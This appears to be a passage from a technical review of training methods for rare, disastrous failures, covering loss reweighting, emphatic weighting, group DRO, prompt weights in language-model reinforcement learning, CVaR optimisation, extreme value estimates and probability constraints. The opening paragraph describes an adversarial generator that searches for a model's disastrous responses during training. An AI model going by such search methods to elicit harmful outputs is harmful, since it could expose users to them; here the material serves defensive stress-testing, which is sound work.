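They also expect the search to get harder as the starting model gets better. In the first setting, q writes about 200,000 responses in a training run. If its failure rate started at one in a million and stayed there, it would have only an 18% chance of writing even one failure. The exponential in the target helps somewhat, because it pushes q toward the worst responses it has found so far, even if none of them is really bad. This can lead q to a disastrous response step by step if there are gradually worse responses in between, but it helps little with a disastrous response that is unlike anything else q has written.

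## Does giving rare cases a larger weight in the loss change what a neural network learns?

Engineers often have a fixed dataset and no simulator to produce more emergencies, but they can still multiply the loss on rare cases by a large number, such as 1,000, before averaging. This deliberately changes the objective, unlike the importance weights in the previous section, which made staged emergencies count for less to keep the objective the same. Whether the larger weight also changes the trained network depends mostly on whether the network can fit every example. If it can, the weight helps it learn the rare cases sooner, but the effect on the network can almost disappear by the end of training.

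### Ten emergencies are still ten examples

Suppose a log covers 100,000 drives, ten of which contain an emergency. The *effective sample size* measures how much information a weighted sample holds:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all examples have equal weight, the effective sample size of a training set with 100,000 examples, ten of them emergencies, is 100,000. It drops to about 1,200 if each emergency gets a weight of 1,000 and every other example keeps a weight of 1. With a weight of 10,000, emergencies make up half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 40. As the weight grows further, the effective sample size approaches ten, the number of emergencies.

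The effective sample size for the ten emergencies is ten at any weight, because equal weights cancel out. If braking prevents the crash in 60% of emergencies, an estimate of that share from ten cases has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, whether each case counts once or a thousand times. With 10,000 staged emergencies, the standard error would be half a point. A larger weight only makes the network fit the same ten cases more closely, including their peculiarities.

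Large weights also make training less steady. Most batches contain no emergency, but when one of the 100 drives in a batch does, that drive counts ten times as much as the other 99 combined. The engineers may therefore have to update the network in smaller steps.

### When the weight decides the outcome

Weights matter most when the network can't avoid mistakes. Suppose the earlier car, which can't distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box, learns by imitating a driver who brakes only for blocks. Boxes are 200 times as common. If each block example gets a weight of w, the imitation loss is lowest when the car brakes with probability w/(200 + w). This is 0.5% without weighting (w = 1), 33% for w = 100 and 83% for w = 1,000.

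A weight of 100 equals the ratio of the two penalties, 10,000 and 100, so the imitation loss then weights each mistake in proportion to its penalty. At that weight, a car that takes the more likely action still holds its speed, which also gives the higher average return. Above a weight of 200, the car brakes for both. Engineers may prefer that, but it is more caution than the penalties justify.

### Interest functions and emphatic weighting

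Reinforcement learning has a formal way to state how much each state matters. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, introduced the *interest function* i(s), a number of at least 0 that the designer assigns to each state. The error of a value estimate then becomes

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,i(s)\,[\,v(s)-\hat v(s)\,]^2$$

where μ(s) is again the state's share of time in the data. In the first section's example, brake lights and a blocked lane had to share one estimate, and the best one was −91.7. An interest of 1,000 in the blocked lane moves it to −989, which cuts the error there from 908 to 11 but raises the error for brake lights from 82 to 979. Mahmood, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning*, accordingly describe interest as a way for the user to allocate the limited resources of the function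 approximator.

Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, apply the same idea to policies. Their objective is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_s \mu(s)\,i(s)\,v(s)$$

where v(s) is the expected return of the policy in training, and a different policy may have collected the data. They prove that the gradient has the same form as in the policy gradient theorem, except that an *emphatic weighting* m(s) replaces the occupancy d(s):

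$$m(s')=\mu(s')\,i(s')+\gamma\sum_s m(s)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,\pi)$$

A state's emphasis is its own interest, scaled by its share of time, plus the discounted emphasis that flows in from the states before it. For the earlier drive, with γ = 0.9 and data from the current policy, an interest of 1,000 in the blocked lane gives:

| State | Share of time | Interest | Share of emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 98.9% | 1 | 94.0% |
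| Brake lights | 1.0% | 1 | 0.9% |
| Blocked lane | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.1% |

The blocked lane's share rises about 50-fold, not 1,000-fold. The return from a blocked lane includes the rest of the drive, so much of the interest passes to the clear road that follows.

Like the occupancy weights discussed earlier, interest hardly matters if the policy can do well in every state at once. Graves and colleagues prove a version of this for their objective. Interest can change the result only when states share parameters and improving the policy in some states makes it worse in others.

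Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, built a small example of such competition. From the start, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. The policy can't tell the two states apart, although they need different actions. State 2 appears in the data three times as often as state 1. When states were weighted by how often they appeared in the data, training drifted toward the action that suits state 2, even when it began from a nearly optimal policy. With emphatic weighting, training found the best policy. Emphatic weighting gave state 1 more weight because the policy being trained usually went there, so the value of the start depended on it.

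Estimating m(s) from a stream of data can involve long products of importance weights, which vary a lot. Graves and colleagues had better results when they trained a separate function to estimate m(s). In all their tests, this version did at least as well as an older method without emphasis.

Researchers have rarely used interest to represent how much is at stake in a state. *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?* (2019) sets interest to 1 for every state in all its experiments. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) uses an interest function to separate how often an observation occurs from how much it counts, but applies it to managing stock rather than preventing disasters.

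### Why the effect of the weights can fade

Loss weights affect which examples a network fits when it can't fit them all, but large networks can often fit every example in their training data. For example, suppose a car's sensor reads x = −1 when the lane is clear and x = +1 when something blocks it. The training data contain 1,000 clear lanes and one blocked lane, which has a weight of w in the loss. A small classifier computes a score ax + b, and the car brakes if the score is positive.

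The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the *margin* m is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. It is a − b for a clear lane and a + b for the blocked one. Increasing a raises both margins, so the loss can always fall a little further and a never stops growing. Meanwhile, b settles near ½ ln(w/1000). The car therefore starts to brake at the reading

$$x^*=-\frac{b}{a}\approx\frac{\ln(1000/w)}{2a}$$

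The weight fixes the numerator, while the denominator keeps growing.

| Weight of the blocked lane | Braking starts at (a = 5) | Braking starts at (a = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

An engineer who chose a weight of a million wanted the car to brake even when the lane looked fairly clear. With enough training, this extra caution disappears, and the boundary ends up halfway between the two readings. This happens slowly because a grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a = 5 to a = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps.

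Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They proved that training a linear classifier with or without weights leads to the same boundary, the one with the largest margin to the nearest examples.

### Cats and dogs with weights of up to 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated each setting with nine random starting points.

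Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but most of that effect had gone by the end. The network was trained nine times with each of 17 weightings, and a majority vote among the nine runs decided each weighting's label for a test image. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Among runs with the same weighting but different random starts, agreement was 78%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the vote removes some randomness from the first, but the choice of weight seems to have mattered little.

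The result also held for BERT, a language model, when it was trained to recognise paraphrases. However, the models with the most extreme loss weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, and the weights would still have a large effect at that point.

Byrd and Lipton also found that an *L2 penalty*, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the effect. In the small classifier, such a penalty stops the parameter a from growing, so the boundary stays where the weighting moved it. But the size of the effect then depends on both the weight and the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose the two together. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't keep the parameters small, and it didn't help. *Batch normalisation*, which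 rescales signals inside the network, preserved some of the effect, but they couldn't explain why.

The weights also had little effect when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the images. No sensible rule could then separate the classes perfectly, but the network could still memorise the errors.

### Training on the worst group

Fixed weights need not balance the losses, since some groups are harder to learn than others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

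$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\,]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group g. The version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) increases a group's weight exponentially with its loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

They tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst-performing group, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

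| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | no benefit | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO fitted almost every training example, including those in the rarest groups. The worst group's training loss was then already close to zero, so group DRO could improve little, although it did help on Waterbirds. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network can't fit every example, and the training method affects which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary training then leaves many of the errors in the rare group, which is why its worst-group accuracy fell as low as 6.7%. Group DRO reduces the errors in that group but lowers average accuracy by up to about three percentage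 points.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To address this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

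They also compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often, after tuning both. Equal sampling came close on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%.

These rare groups make up around 1% of the data, so they are about 100 times as common as the emergencies in the running example. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would most likely contain no examples of a one-in-10,000 event. Group DRO also requires someone to label the groups in advance.

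Minimising the worst group's loss can allow poor performance on common cases when the loss reflects real consequences. Suppose that even the best driving loses 500 in an emergency. Group DRO then does not penalise losses on routine drives unless they exceed 500, because smaller losses leave the maximum unchanged. A policy that lost nearly 500 on every routine drive would have a much lower average return.

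### A theorem that covers changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, no schedule of weights can keep the effect of weighting from fading. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. Generalized reweighting covers any method that gives each example a weight, which may change at every step, and trains on the weighted loss. It includes fixed weights, group DRO and training on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, which is the idea behind CVaR.

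The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each update moves the parameters along the input vectors of the training examples, and the loss weights only determine how far along each. In one experiment, the model had 784 parameters and six training images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. From a given starting point, training could therefore move the parameters in only six independent directions. Exactly one set of parameters reachable from that point fits all six images, so any method that gets the training error to zero must end there. Ordinary training, training with fixed loss weights and group DRO all reached this same solution.

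Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks with squared loss. After long training, the difference between the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks toward zero as the width grows. With an L2 penalty weak enough that the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ by at most order √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. The loss weights can therefore matter only if the penalty makes the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

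The proof assumes that the weights settle at positive values, that training continues for a very long time, and that the network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Real networks may not behave this way. Because the theorem covers only positive weights, it also doesn't rule out the simple remedy of deleting examples, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

### How to keep the weights effective

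In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting examples from one class changed the trained network's predictions, and giving that class a larger weight in the loss didn't undo the change. But balancing the classes by deleting examples discards a lot of data. With ten emergencies in 100,000 drives, it would leave only 20 drives to train on.

Weighting can change what a network has learned if training stops early, and this doesn't require discarding any data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits from each other after 40 steps, the common digits from the rare ones after 150, and the rare digits from each other only after 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their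 simplified model, a class that is R times rarer takes about √R times as long to learn, so a class 10,000 times rarer takes about 100 times as long. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency removes this delay in the model, but the final result is the same with or without weights.

Early stopping is less reliable outside such tests. Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods brought no significant improvement even with early stopping.

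Another remedy is to change the loss. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the fading of the weights' effect to losses that shrink exponentially as the margin grows. Suppose the small classifier's loss instead shrinks like 1/m, where m is the margin. Its two margins then keep a ratio of $(w/1000)^{1/3}$ however long training lasts. The car ends up braking from a reading of 0.82 with w = 1, from 0 with w = 1,000, and from −0.82 with w = 1,000,000. The effect of the weights is now permanent, including any damage from poorly chosen ones. In experiments, a loss of this kind beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy.

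Another method keeps the standard loss but requires larger margins for the rare class. Zhai and colleagues explain that adding a constant to a class's score affects only how training proceeds, while multiplying the score changes the final boundary. For example, if the loss multiplies the blocked lane's score by one third, the blocked lane's margin has to become three times as large as the clear lane's, and the car ends up braking from a reading of −0.5.

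Finally, engineers can train a large network as usual and then retrain only its last layer with weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this for two classes. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, and let δ be the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. For idealised data and squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

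$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual correction for frequency. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that correction alone would give a weight of 4, but the best weight is 7. The formula works only if δ is less than 2π. If δ is larger, the rare class has the higher error rate at any weight.

That condition requires the number of rare examples to be more than half the number of inputs to the last layer. A layer with 512 inputs needs more than 256 rare examples, and ten emergencies are enough for at most 19 inputs. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so the effective number of inputs may be smaller. Stromberg and colleagues saw the same pattern on real photographs: the best weight rose as the number of examples fell. In their theory, weighting also gave much lower error than deleting common examples. But the rare classes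 in their main image tests made up 21% and 9% of the data, and they aimed for equal error rates rather than the least total harm from errors.

### Weights in language-model training

Language-model pretraining is further from a perfect fit, because nobody can predict every next word of a new text, so weights can make a lasting difference. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tests this in a run on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Its rule weights each domain by one over the square root of that domain's loss, so a domain with a quarter of the loss gets twice the weight. The rule settled near the weights that had worked well in separate trials, and the result was competitive with one of those trials.

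This rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Neither do most of the methods that *DataFlex* (2026) reviews, which weight examples by their loss or by their influence on training. One of them favours examples that resemble a chosen validation set. Engineers could fill that set with dangerous cases, but resemblance to a dangerous case still wouldn't measure how much harm a mistake in it would do.

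In reinforcement learning, several algorithms amount to different weights on prompts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write these weights as functions of the pass rate p, the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. (MaxRL is a recent method that maximises the logarithm of the pass rate.)

| Method | Weight | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
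| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.0 | 2 | 100 |
| MaxRL | 1/p | 8 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO's large weight for a prompt with one failure in 10,000 attempts is a theoretical value for very large groups. With groups of eight, such a prompt almost always produces no gradient for the weight to multiply.

CurveRL gives a prompt more weight when fewer prompts have a lower pass rate and when more have a similar one. Sun and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The larger model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 26.7% with CurveRL, 26.4% with MaxRL and 25.1% with GRPO. The gain was bigger when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, with 53.4% for CurveRL, 48.7% for MaxRL and 43.7% for GRPO.

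These weights depend on how hard a prompt is, not on the stakes. A hard puzzle gets a high weight even if a wrong answer does no harm, while MaxRL gives almost the lowest possible weight to a prompt where failure is rare but disastrous. Sun and colleagues argue that no weighting is best for every purpose, because the right one depends on what the designer values. Their definition would allow for stakes. If the goal is the average of c(x)p(x), where c(x) is the harm done by failing on prompt x, the weight is c(x). They don't test this in their experiments, and every wrong answer to their mathematics problems gets the same reward of 0.

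Such a weight could partly fix GRPO, which loses the size of a penalty when it divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the gradient by c(x) after that division would restore the difference between a harmless prompt and one about a live customer database. But c(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so a rude answer about the database and a command that erases it would still get the same correction.

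## Does optimising for the worst outcomes protect against rare disasters?

Loss weights require someone to decide before training which cases matter most. Another approach weights each episode by how it turned out, so that the worst episodes count most, whatever caused them. This makes an agent more careful about bad outcomes in its training data, but it doesn't make rare disasters appear there more often, and it discards most of the data. The more successful versions therefore add something else, such as a simulator that can produce bad conditions or an assumption about how losses grow.

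### The average of the worst outcomes

The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is common in finance. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, give Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}q_\beta(R)\,d\beta$$

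Here $q_\beta(R)$ is the β-quantile, the return that a fraction β of episodes do not exceed. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. (Some papers count from the other end and write α = 0.999 for the worst 0.1%.)

In the emergency example with α = 5%, the worst 5% of episodes include every emergency. Emergencies are only 0.01% of all episodes, so they make up 0.2% of this tail, and the rest is routine driving. The average loss in the tail is 0.002 × 10,000 + 0.998 × 1 = 20.998. An emergency's weight rises by a factor of 1/α = 20, and emergencies account for 95% of the average loss instead of half.

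Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a second form, which needs no sorting:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_k\left\{k-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(k-R,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The number k is a trial threshold. Each episode with a return below k incurs a penalty of 1/α times its shortfall, and the best k is the α-quantile, which is −1 in the example. Routine episodes then have no shortfall and emergencies have a shortfall of 9,999, so the formula gives −1 − 20 × 0.0001 × 9,999 = −20.998, as before. A program can adjust k and the policy together by gradient steps.

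Whether the new objective changes the best policy depends on α. The car that couldn't tell a concrete block from a cardboard box lost 100 in one episode in 50 if it braked for both, and 10,000 in one episode in 10,000 if it braked for neither. At α = 5%, the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes is 40 for braking and 20 for not braking, so the car still shouldn't brake. The two options are equal at α = 1%, and braking is better below that. Engineers who want the extra caution therefore need to know roughly how rare the emergency is to choose α.

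CVaR also can't restore information missing from the reward. If reward clipping caps losses at 10, emergencies add only 0.02 to the tail average at α = 5%.

### Most batches still contain no emergency

Tamar and colleagues derived the standard policy gradient for CVaR. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write its estimate from N episodes as follows (without importance weights):

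$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The algorithm runs the episodes, finds the return $\hat q$ that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and discards the episodes with returns above it. It then makes the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return lies below $\hat q$.

Optimising for the worst outcomes does not change how episodes are sampled. In the emergency example, about 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes still contain no emergency. In those batches, the worst 50 episodes are all routine drives with a return equal to $\hat q$, so the gradient is zero. When a batch does contain an emergency, the gradient is 20 times the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of −1. Multiplying the step size by 20 would have the same effect, and an optimiser such as Adam mostly cancels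 constant factors like this.

Real routine drives vary, so the objective does make a difference in practice. But in nine batches out of ten, the worst 50 drives are ordinary bad ones, such as drives with traffic jams and missed turns, and the agent learns to avoid those. A smaller α doesn't help, because at α = 0.1% the tail of a batch of 1,000 drives is a single drive, which is still routine 90% of the time.

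### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues identified another problem, which they call *blindness to success*. It can stop learning completely. The factor $R_i-\hat q$ in the gradient is never positive, so the update only makes the actions taken in bad episodes less likely. Good episodes are not in the tail, so the algorithm never learns from them.

In the Guarded Maze example, an agent starts in the lower half of a maze, loses one point per step for up to 32 steps, and earns 16 points for reaching a target. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. An agent on this route therefore loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard across all episodes, but an average of about 76 in the worst 5%. The short route gives the best average return, while a longer route around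 the zone gives the best CVaR at α = 5%.

The agent never learned the long route with the standard CVaR gradient. At times it took that route in as many as half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent spent all of the worst episodes wandering without meeting the guard or finding the target. Each of these episodes had a return of −32, so $R_i-\hat q$ was always zero and the policy didn't change.

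Greenberg and colleagues prove that escaping from this situation is very unlikely. A policy has a *tail barrier* of width β if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. If β is larger than α, the probability that training gets past the barrier within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escape is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches reduce it further, because escape depends on an unusual sample in which nearly every episode does better than the barrier.

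Discarding this data also slows learning. At α = 5%, only 20 of 400 episodes affect the update, and at 1% only four do.

### Gradual risk aversion and a sampler for bad conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, addresses each of these problems. It counters blindness to success by starting training with α = 1, which optimises the ordinary average, and steadily lowering α to its target over the first 80% of the run. The agent therefore learns from successful episodes before it begins to concentrate on failures.

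To counter the loss of data, CeSoR makes bad conditions more frequent during training. A sampler controls some features of the environment, such as how often the guard appears and how much the guard charges. After each batch, CeSoR shifts the sampler toward the conditions in the worst fifth of the episodes, until those episodes are as bad as the worst fraction α under the original distribution. Importance weights correct for the altered conditions, and a fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution. If the sampler could draw exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, which would make up for the discarded episodes.

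In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when it had both remedies. With only the gradual schedule, it learned the short route, because the schedule weakens risk aversion for much of the training. With only the sampler, it still failed to learn from successful runs. Greenberg and colleagues also tested the full algorithm on a driving game, in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, and on a program that assigns servers to user requests.

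| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | Standard CVaR gradient | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | Short route | Never learns the long route | Long route |
| Driving game | Rare collisions | Stays too far behind | Safe distance, no collisions |
| Servers | Four by default, slow at peak load | Always eight | Five by default, more at peak load |

In the driving game, where the target was the worst 1% of outcomes, CeSoR's average loss in that tail was 28% lower than that of the other methods. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training even by this measure.

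These dangers are much more common than the emergency in the running example. The leading car has a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so it brakes hard in about 4% of drives, or about 16 in a batch of 400. The emergency occurs in one episode in 10,000, so CeSoR's sampler would first need to find the conditions that cause it. As with RePULSe's second model, the sampler is likely to find them only if gradually worse conditions lead to them.

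The implementation also keeps every importance weight between 1/5 and 5 to avoid instability, so an event counts too much once the sampler makes it more than five times as frequent. If an emergency naturally occurs in one in 10,000 episodes and the sampler stages it in half of them, its weight should be 0.0002. A weight of 0.2 would count it 1,000 times too heavily. This may be welcome for safety, but the agent is no longer optimising the CVaR that the engineers chose.

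### Being cautious only where it matters

Luo and colleagues object that many tasks don't allow engineers to control the environment in this way. Their method changes the policy instead. In most states, they argue, a cautious agent should act like any other. A driver on an empty highway, for instance, has no reason to slow down. They therefore mix two policies:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a\mid s)$$

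Here $\pi^n$ is trained to maximise average return, $\pi'$ is an adjustable policy, and $w(s)$ is the probability of using $\pi'$ in state $s$. The CVaR gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$ on the worst episodes. A separate algorithm trains $\pi^n$ from a replay buffer of all episodes, including those the CVaR gradient leaves out. Because $\pi^n$ often succeeds, fewer episodes end with the same low return, which makes the CVaR gradient less likely to vanish.

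In a small maze with one risky square, the cautious route differed from the ordinary one mainly in the first move. After training, w(s) was high only around the start, and the agent relied on the ordinary policy elsewhere. Luo and colleagues also report success on some simulated robot tasks where training with the standard CVaR gradient produced no reasonable behaviour. They train the neural network for $\pi^n$ alongside the rest because training it in advance often led to a poor result.

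The mixture makes better use of the agent's episodes, which helps with blindness to success. But it doesn't produce emergencies, and most batches contain none.

### Estimating disasters from smaller losses

Insurers and dam builders also have to plan for events worse than any on record. *Extreme value theory* lets them estimate the risk of such events from moderately bad ones. It relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means extreme losses are more common.

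Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this to estimate CVaR during training:

1. Run a batch of episodes and choose a threshold u, somewhere between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the losses. An automatic test checks which thresholds give a good fit.
2. Fit σ and ξ to the amounts by which losses exceed u.
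3. Compute the average loss in the worst fraction α from the fitted distribution:

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\Pr(\text{loss}>u)}{\alpha}$$

4. Repeat with slightly changed policies to find out which change lowers this estimate, and update the policy.

If no threshold fits, the algorithm uses the ordinary average of the worst losses.

The extreme value method can use many more episodes than ordinary estimation. In one test, each batch had 2,000 episodes and the target was the worst 0.2%, so ordinary estimation relied on only four episodes, while the extreme value method could use up to about 400. The extreme value method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as extreme losses became more common. However, this was an ideal case because the losses came from exactly the distribution that the method assumes.

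In their second, more realistic test, a bank has sold an option, which obliges it to pay if a share price rises above a set level, and must decide how much of one component of its risk to offset. Davar and colleagues ran a million simulations for each of several candidate values and found that the best was about 60%. With only 1,000 or 10,000 simulations per update, the extreme value method came much closer to the best value than ordinary estimation did, especially with 1,000, though neither method settled on it exactly.

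The extrapolation can be very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 10% of drives have a loss above 50, σ is 20, and engineers want the average loss in the worst 0.01% of drives. The formula gives about 450 for ξ = 0.2, 1,320 for ξ = 0.4 and 5,280 for ξ = 0.6. With 200 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily be consistent with either end of this range.

### Neural networks and different kinds of disaster

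Davar and colleagues' method simulates a separate batch for each policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of them. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid this by estimating σ and ξ from the mean and variance of the losses above the threshold. With the threshold held fixed, ordinary backpropagation can then compute the gradient for the whole network at once.

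Two networks were trained to offset the risk of another option and reduce the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. The share price occasionally jumped by a large amount. One network used the extreme value estimate, and the other used the average of the worst sampled losses. The table shows losses on new simulated price paths, where a negative loss is a gain.

| | All paths: ordinary CVaR | All paths: extreme value | Extreme paths: ordinary CVaR | Extreme paths: extreme value |
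|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, where the option's payout was in the highest 0.1%, the extreme value method cut the average loss by 43% without visibly worsening results elsewhere. The advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. In a separate comparison of training runs, the extreme value method learned faster and more steadily at first, but after about 20 of 50 passes both methods had similar CVaR on validation data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the gain on extreme paths doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

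Price jumps weren't rare in the training data. At the jump rate used, about one path in 40 contains a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 jumps. The network trained on many jumps and had to estimate how bad the worst ones would be.

But extrapolating from observed losses can underestimate disasters of a different kind. For example, if losses on routine drives follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a batch of 2,000 drives may contain no emergency, which happens 82% of the time. A good fit to the routine losses then gives an average loss of about 10 in the worst 0.01% of drives, while the true value is 10,000. The losses from traffic jams fit the theory well, but they contain no information about collisions. The goodness-of-fit test can't reveal the mistake because it uses only losses that occurred.

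### Limiting the probability of a disaster

Engineers may prefer a fixed constraint to a trade-off, for example that the cost of an episode exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε. Such a constraint is hard to check when ε is small. Tangri and Calliess (2026) show in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that if training counts how often the cost exceeds ℓ, the relative variance of the estimate grows like 1/(pN), where p is the true probability of exceeding ℓ and N is the number of samples. An estimate based on CVaR has the same problem, with ε in place of p.

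Their method, Canary, uses only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost, which it can estimate from every episode. By Cantelli's inequality, the constraint holds for any distribution of costs if

$$\ell-\mu\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For ε = 2%, the mean cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. For ε = 0.01%, it has to be 100 standard deviations below, which few useful policies will achieve.

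Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε = 2% on a walking robot with limited energy, a robot that has to avoid hazards, and a small icy grid. Each entry gives the share of episodes over the limit, followed by the average reward.

| Task | No constraint | CVaR constraint | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 69.4% / 1,321 | 3.8% / 123 | 0.2% / 81 |
| Hazards | 51.2% / 69.0 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 1.1% / 4.0 |
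| Icy grid | 30.8% / 1.0 | 2.0% / 0.93 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary stayed furthest below the limit but gave up between 28% and 38% of the reward that the CVaR method kept. (A policy that really met the CVaR constraint would also have met the 2% limit, so the 3.8% for the walking robot must come from errors in estimation or training.)

Canary is stable only if costs occur in many episodes. If only crashes have a cost, the mean and standard deviation of the cost are as hard to estimate as the crash probability. Adding a constant routine cost of 1 doesn't help, because a batch without an emergency would then have a standard deviation of zero, and the constraint would seem to hold by a wide margin.

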